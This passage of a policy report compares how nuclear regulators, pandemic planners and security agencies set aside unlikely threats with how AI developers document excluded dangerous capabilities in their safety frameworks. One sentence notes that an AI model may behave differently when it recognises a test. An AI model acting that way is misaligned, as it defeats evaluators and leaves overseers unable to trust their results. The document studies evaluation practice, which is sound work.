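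Even after the Three Mile Island accident, the first new draft environmental impact statements followed the old practice, with only a note that the accident had not been considered. In March 1980, Shea (1980), a lawyer at the Council on Environmental Quality, sent the NRC the results of the Council's review. The Council called the accident sections "largely perfunctory" and found nearly identical wording in virtually every statement, whatever the plant's size, design or location.

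The NRC's staff considered moving accidents like Three Mile Island into Class 8 and continuing to ignore the rest of Class 9, but rejected the idea because nobody could yet say where the new boundary should be. They recommended abolishing the classes instead, and the commissioners approved the new policy by three votes to two on May 15, 1980 (Chilk, 1980, *Staff Requirements*).

Denton (1980), in *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy*, sent for publication an interim policy on "very low probability accidents that are physically possible". The policy stopped environmental statements from omitting these accidents, mainly because Class 9 accidents dominated the risk, according to the Reactor Safety Study. New statements had to cover core melts, give roughly equal attention to the probability of a release and to its consequences, and identify the main uncertainties. The staff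 expected the accident section to grow to 10 or 15 pages. They estimated that the first would take one person four months and later ones one or two months, which is at least 20 times as long as before.

The majority wrote in the policy that it expected the new analyses to reach conclusions similar to the old ones, and that the change was generally no reason to reopen past decisions. The two dissenting commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected that nobody could reassess a mistake fairly while announcing the answer in advance. I think they were right, although the majority's prediction might still have been correct.

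In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985), the agency set out how it would deal with accidents beyond the design basis. It then relied on a policy statement that existing designs were safe enough when it refused to consider design changes that might limit a severe accident at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. A court ruled that this was inadequate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. (Opponents of other plants later fought a similar legal battle over terrorism.)

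### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a calculation of the danger almost three years before the disaster. The heights below come from the inquiries by Japan's parliament and government, which both finished in July 2012. They are in metres above the plant's reference level, which is close to sea level. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

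| Year | Basis | Tsunami height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO's calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with updated data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual flood around Units 1 to 4 | About 11.5 to 15.5 m |

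The 2002 method left out large tsunami-producing earthquakes in the deep trench off Fukushima because none had been recorded there. That same year, the government's earthquake research body concluded that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8.2, could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. It estimated the probability within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

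TEPCO's engineers tested this in 2008 by moving a model of an 1896 earthquake from further north to the sea off Fukushima. The model gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO's reasons were that experts disagreed about the government body's conclusion and that there was no established model of such an earthquake off Fukushima.

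Muto had therefore postponed a decision until the Society answered. But TEPCO did not protect the plant against the higher wave in the meantime, and the study was still unfinished in March 2011.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, an earthquake researcher on a government panel, asked why TEPCO's safety review had left out a huge earthquake and tsunami in the year 869. TEPCO calculated that a repeat would produce a tsunami about 9 metres high, which was below ground level at the plant but well above the 6.1 metres the company was using. The parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre result on March 7, 2011.

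Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. New standards in 2013, which applied to existing plants as well as new ones, required operators to prepare for severe accidents. Such preparation had previously been voluntary.

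### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made, but Japanese courts have mostly been more sympathetic to TEPCO's managers. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence because it found that the government body's conclusion was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut down the plant. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two surviving defendants final in March 2025.

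Shareholders had more success at first. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, finding that they could have foreseen the tsunami and that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025 because it judged the evidence available before the disaster too weak to hold them responsible.

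In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court also ruled, by three votes to one, that the government did not have to compensate residents. The court concluded that a sea wall built for the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one TEPCO had modelled and the water came over a much wider front. The close match between the calculated 15.7 metres and the actual flood is therefore partly a coincidence.

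These rulings are a fair warning against hindsight. Other alarming calculations have no doubt turned out to be wrong, and a company can't close a plant for each one. But the courts were deciding whether to punish individuals or make them pay, which requires stronger evidence than deciding to investigate further or protect a generator from flooding. When the possible result is a nuclear disaster, a 6% chance over 30 years easily justifies cheap precautions, even if the experts who estimated it have only a one-in-ten chance of being right.

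### Three different mistakes

Analysts can get the probability of an accident wrong by relying on too little history. TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 6.1 metres depended on a record too short to include every kind of earthquake. Analysts can also wrongly treat failures as independent. If two generators each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a flood that disables both makes that about 100 times higher. The Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised the Reactor Safety Study for failing to measure such common causes of failure. The tsunami was a common cause at Fukushima.

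Another mistake is to ignore an accident's consequences because its estimated probability is low, even though that estimate may be correct. Suppose the experts polled in 1957 were right. A one-in-a-million annual chance of $7 billion in damage is an expected loss of $7,000 a year, or $280,000 over 40 years of operation, without counting the deaths. If two months of an analyst's time cost $10,000 (an invented figure), the analysis would pay for itself by reducing that loss by about 4%. It could plausibly do so by leading the company to choose a less populated site. The regulators could have made this comparison in 1971, but they had excluded the accidents before estimating either their probability or the benefit of analyzing them.

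TEPCO failed in a different way in 2008. Its engineers found evidence of a higher risk, but the company left the plant's defences unchanged. The NRC did something similar in January 1979, when it accepted that its best estimates were unreliable but kept the omission that depended on them. More testing does not solve this problem. The organisation needs to decide beforehand what evidence would make it act, who must see that evidence and what precautions will apply while experts argue about it.

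These cases don't show how often it is a mistake to exclude an unlikely accident. People remember them because accidents followed, and histories rarely cover the dangers that regulators correctly ignored. Most of the plants whose environmental statements omitted Class 9 accidents never had one.

### What nuclear analysts have that AI evaluators lack

Nuclear analysts start with much better information than AI evaluators do. A reactor has a fixed design, and engineers know what its parts do. Many plants use similar valves and pumps, so analysts can count how often they fail. Physics also rules out some accidents. For example, the fuel in an ordinary power plant contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a nuclear weapon.

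AI evaluators have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. A developer may change a model every few months, and users can give it new tools without changing the model. Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators therefore have even less reason than the regulators of 1971 to call a probability "so small" without a calculation, and an AI fault tree would need wider error margins than the Reactor Safety Study's.

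AI evaluators can repeat a simulated cyberattack hundreds of times, whereas nobody could melt hundreds of reactor cores to check Rasmussen's estimate. Repetition helps only in estimating the probability that a model has the capability. Estimating the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster is closer to estimating the risk of a tsunami, because the record is short and may not include the worst event.

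## Threats that pandemic planners, risk registers and security agencies set aside

TEPCO's tsunami estimate relied on a historical record too short to include the worst case. British pandemic planners also had a short record, with three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century and one international outbreak of the coronavirus disease SARS in 2002 and 2003. They prepared for another influenza pandemic and assumed that any other new disease would cause only a small outbreak.

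### How the UK turned threats into scenarios

Baroness Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, describes how the UK chose which emergencies to prepare for. She is a retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and this was its first report. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, was responsible for this choice and produced a National Risk Assessment looking five years ahead. In 2019 the Secretariat merged it with a separate assessment of national security risks. The full assessments were secret, and the public saw only a version called the National Risk Register.

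The Secretariat chose to group similar threats rather than list every one, and wrote a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group. Each scenario had to be challenging but plausible, meet a threshold of likelihood, and represent the consequences of its group. A threat could therefore be left out because it seemed improbable or because planners thought another scenario already covered it.

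There were two scenarios for infectious disease in humans. The table gives the harm that planners assumed in each. "Casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
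| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

UK planners had no scenario between their 2019 figure for deaths from a new disease and their much higher figure for influenza. Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the figure for a new disease but only about a quarter of the figure for influenza. The planners had considered a deadlier disaster than Covid-19, but not a large outbreak of anything other than influenza.

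### Why planning centred on influenza

The planners had good reasons to put influenza first. Experts throughout the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale health emergency, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. At the worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths, that comes to 22,500 expected deaths a year, far more than most risks on any national list.

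The figure for other diseases had a much weaker basis. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, a panel of experts, called an outbreak of a new disease "likely" and "probable" but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The health department still needed numbers for the scenario, so it took them from SARS alone and put the impact at 200 deaths.

Even someone who thought a coronavirus pandemic unlikely could have seen the problem with this. If an outbreak that killed 200,000 people had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss was 200 deaths a year, as many as if the SARS-sized outbreak happened every year.

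### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She found five flaws in its risk assessments, the first being that influenza was their only pandemic-scale scenario. She judged that a larger coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, because SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had appeared within the previous twenty years. She called its absence from the assessments a fundamental error by the health department and the Secretariat. She therefore disagreed with the several witnesses and departments that had described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

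The missing scenario mattered because neither existing scenario included contact tracing for a large outbreak. The influenza scenario assumed widespread illness and left out anything the government might do to reduce it, so planners gave little thought to stopping the spread. The scenario for other diseases assumed that officials would trace the contacts of infected people, and that this would end the outbreak while it was small. In 2020, the UK did not have a contact tracing system that it could expand quickly enough.

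The assessments were also falsely reassuring. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, so the system aimed to build capabilities that the government could adapt quickly. Writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the Secretariat had. Her general point is right, but one more disease scenario would have been a small addition for a country that ranked pandemics as its gravest civil risk. The plan also depended on having suitable capabilities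 to adapt, and the country had no contact tracing on a national scale.

The UK government had already heard some of these criticisms. In a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine worried that people would mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment only "variably" to decide how to prevent emergencies. He raised the matter twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he had begun to repeat himself.

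In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the UK government not to set its priorities mainly by likelihood, because nobody can assess likelihood confidently across all risks. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, agrees that likelihood should carry less weight, and the Inquiry recommends replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios. The evidence supports using more scenarios more strongly than it supports giving likelihood less weight. The planners' mistake was to assume an impact without estimating the chance of anything worse, and a rough estimate would have helped them.

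The 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. Hallett welcomed them but considered them unfinished. In July 2024, the UK government announced a review of national resilience in response to her report.

### Volcanic ash

The same risk assessment had failed in a simpler way ten years before Covid-19. In 2009 the government dropped volcanic ash disruption from its list of major risks despite warnings, according to *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*, The Independent's report on an investigation by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and its ash closed British airports and stranded thousands of passengers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

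The exclusion is hard to defend on grounds of probability. A later UK government summary of transport hazards cites research that puts the chance of an ash plume over northern Europe at 20% in any ten years, or about 11% over the five years that the risk assessment covered, if the chance is the same every year. The government's estimate of 3% a year for pandemic influenza gives about 14% over the same period. Planners therefore left out a hazard nearly as likely as the one at the top of their list. The ash estimate comes from research after the eruption, and not every plume would close airports. Still, Iceland's volcanoes have a long record of eruptions, and the Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) maintained that earth scientists knew the risk well and that officials had largely ignored their warnings.

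The committee was most critical of how the government used its scientists. It objected that officials often sought scientific advice only after an emergency had begun (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). It also called it "a serious concern" that the chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, had had little or no input to the risk assessment (Smulian, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, 2011). Beddington accepted that volcanic ash should probably have been on the risk register, given how often volcanoes erupt in Iceland.

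After the eruption, the government added two volcanic scenarios, according to The Herald. One of them, modelled on a 1783 eruption that released huge amounts of gas, became one of its three highest-priority natural hazards. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption* now allows for up to 15 days of severe disruption to flights and another 10 days of moderate disruption. These changes were sensible, but the government made them only in response to the disaster, when involving volcanologists in 2009 would have cost almost nothing.

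### Aircraft as weapons before September 2001

American officials had imagined suicide attacks with aircraft well before September 11, 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, listed several warnings:

- In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.
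- In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters.
- In August 1998 intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. They could not confirm it.
- In September 1998 they circulated a report, also unconfirmed, of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city.

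In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to authorise any action, and there was no procedure for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a "suicide hijacking operation" among its main scenarios for an al-Qaeda hijacking. It judged the operation unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. In the formula from the first section, the analysts gave a low value to the chance of an attempt. That estimate depended on the assumption that al-Qaeda wanted to negotiate, which the analysts had good reason to doubt because the group had already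 used suicide bombers in trucks.

While preparing an exercise about a war in Korea, planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered including a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped it early on because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract too much from the war. NORAD did practise for other hijackings, but only of aircraft arriving from abroad, which would give it time to respond.

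The 9/11 Commission focused less on who had thought of using aircraft as weapons than on what was done with the idea. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts imagine how an enemy might attack, identify signs of preparation, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission wrote that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warnings about terrorism, did not apply them to attacks using aircraft as weapons.

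It also concluded that analysts who took the attackers' point of view would probably soon have seen that al-Qaeda needed suicide operatives able to fly large jets, and had never had any. Flight training was therefore a sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described suspected extremists taking aviation training. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and CIA officials briefed their director under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Nobody had set up the warning system to pick up such reports, so they had no effect on it. The centre had created a branch for this kind of analysis that summer, and the branch's head started work on September 10.

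The Commission was careful about hindsight, and quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of reported threats. He also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted all of it at once. The Commission recognised that NORAD could hardly have justified an expensive change in its defences for something that had never happened. These are good reasons to forgive officials for not rebuilding air defence, but they are a much weaker excuse for not having an analyst spend a little time on an attack that several agencies had already described.

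### Two courts on terrorism at nuclear sites

After the September 11 attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a "top to bottom" review of security at nuclear sites. It still refused to discuss terrorism in the environmental studies that the National Environmental Policy Act required, because it considered an attack too remote and speculative. Its predecessor had left Class 9 accidents, the most severe category, out of those studies for much the same reason.

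A residents' group challenged the refusal in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states. The case concerned a new store for spent fuel, with up to 140 steel and concrete casks, at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California. The NRC gave four grounds for leaving terrorism out, and the court rejected them all:

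| The NRC's ground | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An attack is too far removed from the expected results of granting a licence | The NRC declared this without support, while it was working hard to defend nuclear sites against such attacks |
| Nobody can determine the risk, so an analysis would be meaningless | An agency can study likely methods of attack, weak points and releases without a precise probability |
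| The law does not require a worst-case analysis | True, but a study of a terrorist attack need not be a worst-case analysis |
| Security matters are too sensitive for a public process | Secrecy may limit what an agency publishes, but doesn't excuse it from the analysis |

The second answer is the most useful for evaluators. The court pointed out that the NRC itself, in a 1983 statement on severe accidents, had recommended using expert judgement and assumed scenarios for sabotage and other events with little data. If agencies could exclude a threat because they had not quantified it, they would leave out the threats they understood least.

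The ruling required the NRC to do the analysis but left the conclusion open. In 2007 the NRC's staff wrote a supplementary study, which again found no significant environmental effect, and the same court, the Ninth Circuit, accepted it in 2011. The court applied the rule again in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), holding that the Navy had to address a possible attack on a site in San Diego and had done so adequately.

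The Third Circuit (2009), the appeals court that covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result. The state's environmental department wanted the NRC to study an attack by aircraft before it renewed the Oyster Creek power plant's licence for 20 years, and the court upheld the NRC's refusal. The court held that terrorist attacks are too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of renewing a licence, according to ELR's summary, *New Jersey Dep't of Envtl. Protection v. NRC* (2009). It also found that an attack would have no worse effects than a severe accident, according to Courthouse News. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticised the court for not considering the purpose of the environmental law.

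The two courts were partly answering different questions. The western court asked whether an attack was too remote and speculative to discuss, which is largely a question of probability. The eastern court asked whether renewing a licence would cause an attack that somebody else chose to make, and even a very likely threat can fail that test. The eastern court's test is a poor reason for an AI developer to exclude a threat, because most misuse of a model depends on somebody else's choice.

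The Third Circuit's other argument, about severe accidents, is better. A separate analysis of a threat may add little if an existing one already covers its consequences. But this holds only if the existing scenario actually represents the omitted threat. British planners assumed that influenza could represent other threats, and OpenAI makes the same kind of assumption when it uses biological test results as indicators of a model's chemical capabilities.

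### What it cost to act on swine flu in 1976

Acting on an unlikely threat can also go wrong. In early 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen became seriously ill and one died. Scientists thought the virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and nobody could rule out another. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population, and Congress provided $135 million.

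Vaccination began on October 1 and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus did not spread beyond the base, and no pandemic followed. But some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases in total. Around 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died. The government stopped the programme on December 16.

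It was reasonable to prepare for a swine flu pandemic in March 1976. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had killed about 100,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of another like it (an invented figure) would have meant 2,000 expected deaths. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the vaccination program for the government in 1978, thought officials had been wrong to decide on making the vaccine and giving it to people at the same time. They could have ordered the vaccine in spring and decided in autumn whether to use it. By October, months had passed without an outbreak outside Fort Dix, New Jersey, and stockpiling the vaccine would have kept most of the protection while avoiding nearly all the harm. Officials had not decided beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

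The case is therefore evidence against acting on a small probability all at once, but much weaker evidence against keeping the threat on the list. It also shows why fear of a disaster is a poor guide to how much to do about it, as Sunstein argued in discussing probability neglect. The AI equivalent would be withholding a model from everyone because of a capability that later tests failed to find.

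### Correct exclusions leave no inquiry behind

Most of these cases, like the nuclear accidents, are known because something terrible happened. No inquiry has studied the threats that officials left out of the UK's risk assessments and that never occurred.

Even officials who estimated every risk correctly would face some critical inquiries. Suppose they exclude 1,000 threats, each of which has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. About ten will happen within ten years. Each may lead to an inquiry, which will probably find somebody who gave a warning, because somebody warns about almost everything.

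To find out how often exclusions fail, researchers would need a complete set of them, including the many where the threat never occurred. For each exclusion, they would need the date, the reason, the estimated probability, the period the estimate covered and a clear definition of what would count as the threat occurring. They could then check whether threats that officials had put at 0.1% a year happened about that often. To study the opposite mistake, keeping threats that could have been left out, they would need the same information about threats that stayed on the list, along with what governments spent on them.

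Checking an estimate of 0.1% a year would take a lot of data. If an agency excluded 50 threats and none occurred in ten years, the formula used earlier for a run of failed tests would give an upper bound of about 0.6% a year for each threat, six times the estimate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 300 excluded threats, with none occurring in ten years. The formula also assumes that the threats are independent. Counting near misses would help, because they are more common than disasters.

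Nobody seems to have assembled a record of how often planners were right to set a threat aside. The UK has published its National Risk Register since 2008, so outsiders can look for emergencies that happened but were not listed. They cannot count the threats that were correctly left out, because the full assessments are secret. The public record for dangerous AI capabilities is even shorter, because developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023.

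### Disease X and the move to families of pathogens

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The name stood for a serious epidemic from a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people. The other entries were known diseases such as Ebola and SARS.

A placeholder such as the WHO's "Disease X" gives researchers and funders a reason to work on tools that would be useful against many diseases, such as quickly adaptable vaccine technologies and plans for running clinical trials during an outbreak. It also makes clear that a list of known threats is incomplete. But nobody can make a vaccine for Disease X, test for it or say how much to spend on it, and the entry doesn't oblige anyone to act. Even after the WHO had added Disease X, the UK's 2019 assessment assumed that a new disease other than influenza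 would kill 200 people.

In July 2024 the WHO published a framework that prioritizes whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists had assessed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria. For many families the framework names a prototype, a pathogen that researchers can study closely so that what they learn will help against its relatives, including undiscovered ones.

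This approach had already worked once. Before 2020, scientists studying MERS had learned how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Pfizer and Moderna both used that technique in their Covid-19 vaccines. By studying a known disease, the researchers had prepared for part of an unknown one, which they could not have known to do from a bare placeholder.

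Preparing for whole families of pathogens also has limits. Knowledge about a prototype helps less with distant relatives, and not at all with a pathogen from a family that nobody has studied. Scientists must also decide which families are the most dangerous, which still requires judging likelihood. And a vaccine design is only one part of preparation, so the research on MERS did not give the UK a contact-tracing system.

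AI evaluators could borrow both ideas. The "unknown unknowns" category in OpenAI's first framework was a placeholder of this kind, and it would have been more useful if OpenAI had assigned it a fixed amount of specialist time. Evaluators could also group capabilities that depend on similar skills and test one demanding member of each group. Molecular manufacturing, for example, might share a group with protein design. It is hard to know which capabilities belong together, because evaluators have no equivalent of the gene comparisons that show virologists how closely two viruses are related. A model can also be excellent at one task and surprisingly bad at another that looks almost the same.

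## How inclusions and exclusions are documented

Developers mainly use their safety frameworks, each model's system card, and reports to regulators to record which dangerous capabilities they have chosen to evaluate. These documents mostly cover what the developer tests. Many developers give no reason for leaving a capability out, and those that do usually explain it in a sentence or two.

### Where exclusions appear

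A developer's safety framework is the best place to look, because it sets out the risks the developer covers across all its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually informative because it names OpenAI's research categories and explains why OpenAI moved some of them off the tracked list.

Readers can find unmentioned exclusions by comparing a framework with an independent catalogue. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI prioritises only three of them for evaluation. The real gap is smaller, because some of the other 21 match OpenAI's research categories, and others, such as discrimination, don't belong on a list of possible catastrophes. Still, the comparison gives outsiders a list of omissions to ask about.

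System cards are less helpful. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark covers only the company's three established domains, so readers have to notice for themselves that manipulation is missing and look elsewhere for the reason. OpenAI's card for o3-mini included a persuasion rating, but the company's rules no longer call for one, so OpenAI could drop it from later cards without explanation.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out, so someone who read only that version would not know that xAI had proposed them or that Grok 4 had exceeded any.

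Other developers have no framework. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute had independent experts grade nine AI companies, recommends that Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each publish one. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether these companies considered a risk and chose to leave it out or never thought of it.

### How SaferAI scored the reasons

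One of SaferAI's 65 criteria is that "exclusions are clearly justified and documented". A developer can meet it by covering all the main risks in the research literature and dividing loss of control into more specific risks. Otherwise, it must give a strong reason for each risk it leaves out, based on published research, threat modelling it explains openly, or a review by named outside experts. SaferAI gives further credit to developers that list capabilities they might monitor later and state exactly what would make them start monitoring each one.

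The twelve developers scored as follows:

| Score | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI did best because it explained its research categories, particularly nuclear weapons, where SaferAI could see how the reasons followed from a threat model. It lost marks over persuasion because it didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet. SaferAI also thought OpenAI's measurability criterion might be too strict, since a danger can't be dismissed just because there is no good test for it.

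Anthropic explained in a footnote that it had left out persuasion because it was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". SaferAI objected that poor understanding is a reason to do more threat modelling. Anthropic also put cyber operations on a list for further investigation instead of giving them a full threshold. It suggested that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out loss of control.

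SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10%, even though it credits the company with covering all four risk areas it looked for and with breaking down loss of control. On a plain reading, that should have earned a much higher score. SaferAI may have wanted a more detailed breakdown.

An earlier Future of Life Institute score sheet used almost the same criterion and gave 10% to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 0% to Meta and xAI. OpenAI's score may have risen from 10% to 50% because its framework changed, the scoring changed, or both. Differences of one step on the scale therefore don't mean much. It is clearer that nine of the twelve developers gave little or no reason for their exclusions.

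The study has other limits. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 received one of the three highest scores. The scores measure whether a developer documented a process, not how good the process was. Some scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and Meta has replaced its framework too.

Developers also have little to gain from improving on this criterion, which makes up only 5% of the total score. It counts for half of a section worth 40% of one of the assessment's four equally weighted parts. A developer could explain none of its exclusions and still score up to 95%.

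### Cohere's reason for leaving out nuclear and autonomy risks

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, has published the most direct defence of leaving out risks that other developers test for. Cohere's framework (2025) concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring" given what language models do well and how they fail. It gives radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication as examples of the catastrophic risks that other developers focus on. Cohere, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, considers studies of the likelihood of such harms "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", often without clear threat models or developed methods.

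Cohere also objected that studies of biological risk looked only at access to information, ignored the other steps that lead to harm, and didn't systematically compare AI models with other tools such as the internet.

That was a fair criticism in February 2025, but the 153-person laboratory trial has since compared AI models with the internet on practical work. Its main result was not significant, so Cohere could reasonably make the same decision again. It would need a new reason, though, because the old one relied partly on a research gap that has narrowed.

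Cohere does record some unlikely harms. Its framework has a table of four possible harms, with the likelihood and severity of each:

| Harm | Likelihood in business use | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory results, for example in hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for malware | Low | High to very high |

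Cohere explains that the last two are unlikely because businesses usually control how their staff use company systems. It keeps them in its assessment anyway, and adds that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. This is a good short record of an unlikely harm because it includes the estimate, the reason for it and a circumstance that would change the estimate. The table has no row for nuclear weapons or autonomy.

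SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for prioritising severe and probable risks, the highest score of the twelve, but only 10% for explaining its exclusions. SaferAI objected that Cohere didn't explain how it had reached the decision or what would change it. When Cohere (2025) announced the framework, it said it focused on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". A developer that follows this rule literally will not list a danger until somebody else has measured it.

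### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 both require a good deal of documentation. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it make ten safety and security commitments, which Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | The developer writes a framework and notifies the EU's AI Office | Large developers publish a framework |
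| Each model | The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market, and keeps it up to date | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments |
| Public access | Summaries "as necessary" | Full documents, apart from permitted redactions |
| Reasons for leaving out a risk | Not in any of the ten commitments | Not required |

The more detailed measures under the EU commitments come closer to requiring reasons. A Model Report must describe how the developer identified risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting them would no longer hold. These conditions are very similar to reopening conditions, which are stated events or findings that send an excluded capability back for review. But they apply to risks the developer has identified and accepted, not to ones that never reached the list.

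According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them. An official could ask a developer why its report leaves out a risk, but if nobody recorded the reason at the time, the developer may have to reconstruct it from memory.

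SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Removing a capability from the published list would probably count as a material change. This provision does not require a developer to justify leaving out a capability it never listed, so it is stricter for developers that list a danger and later drop it.

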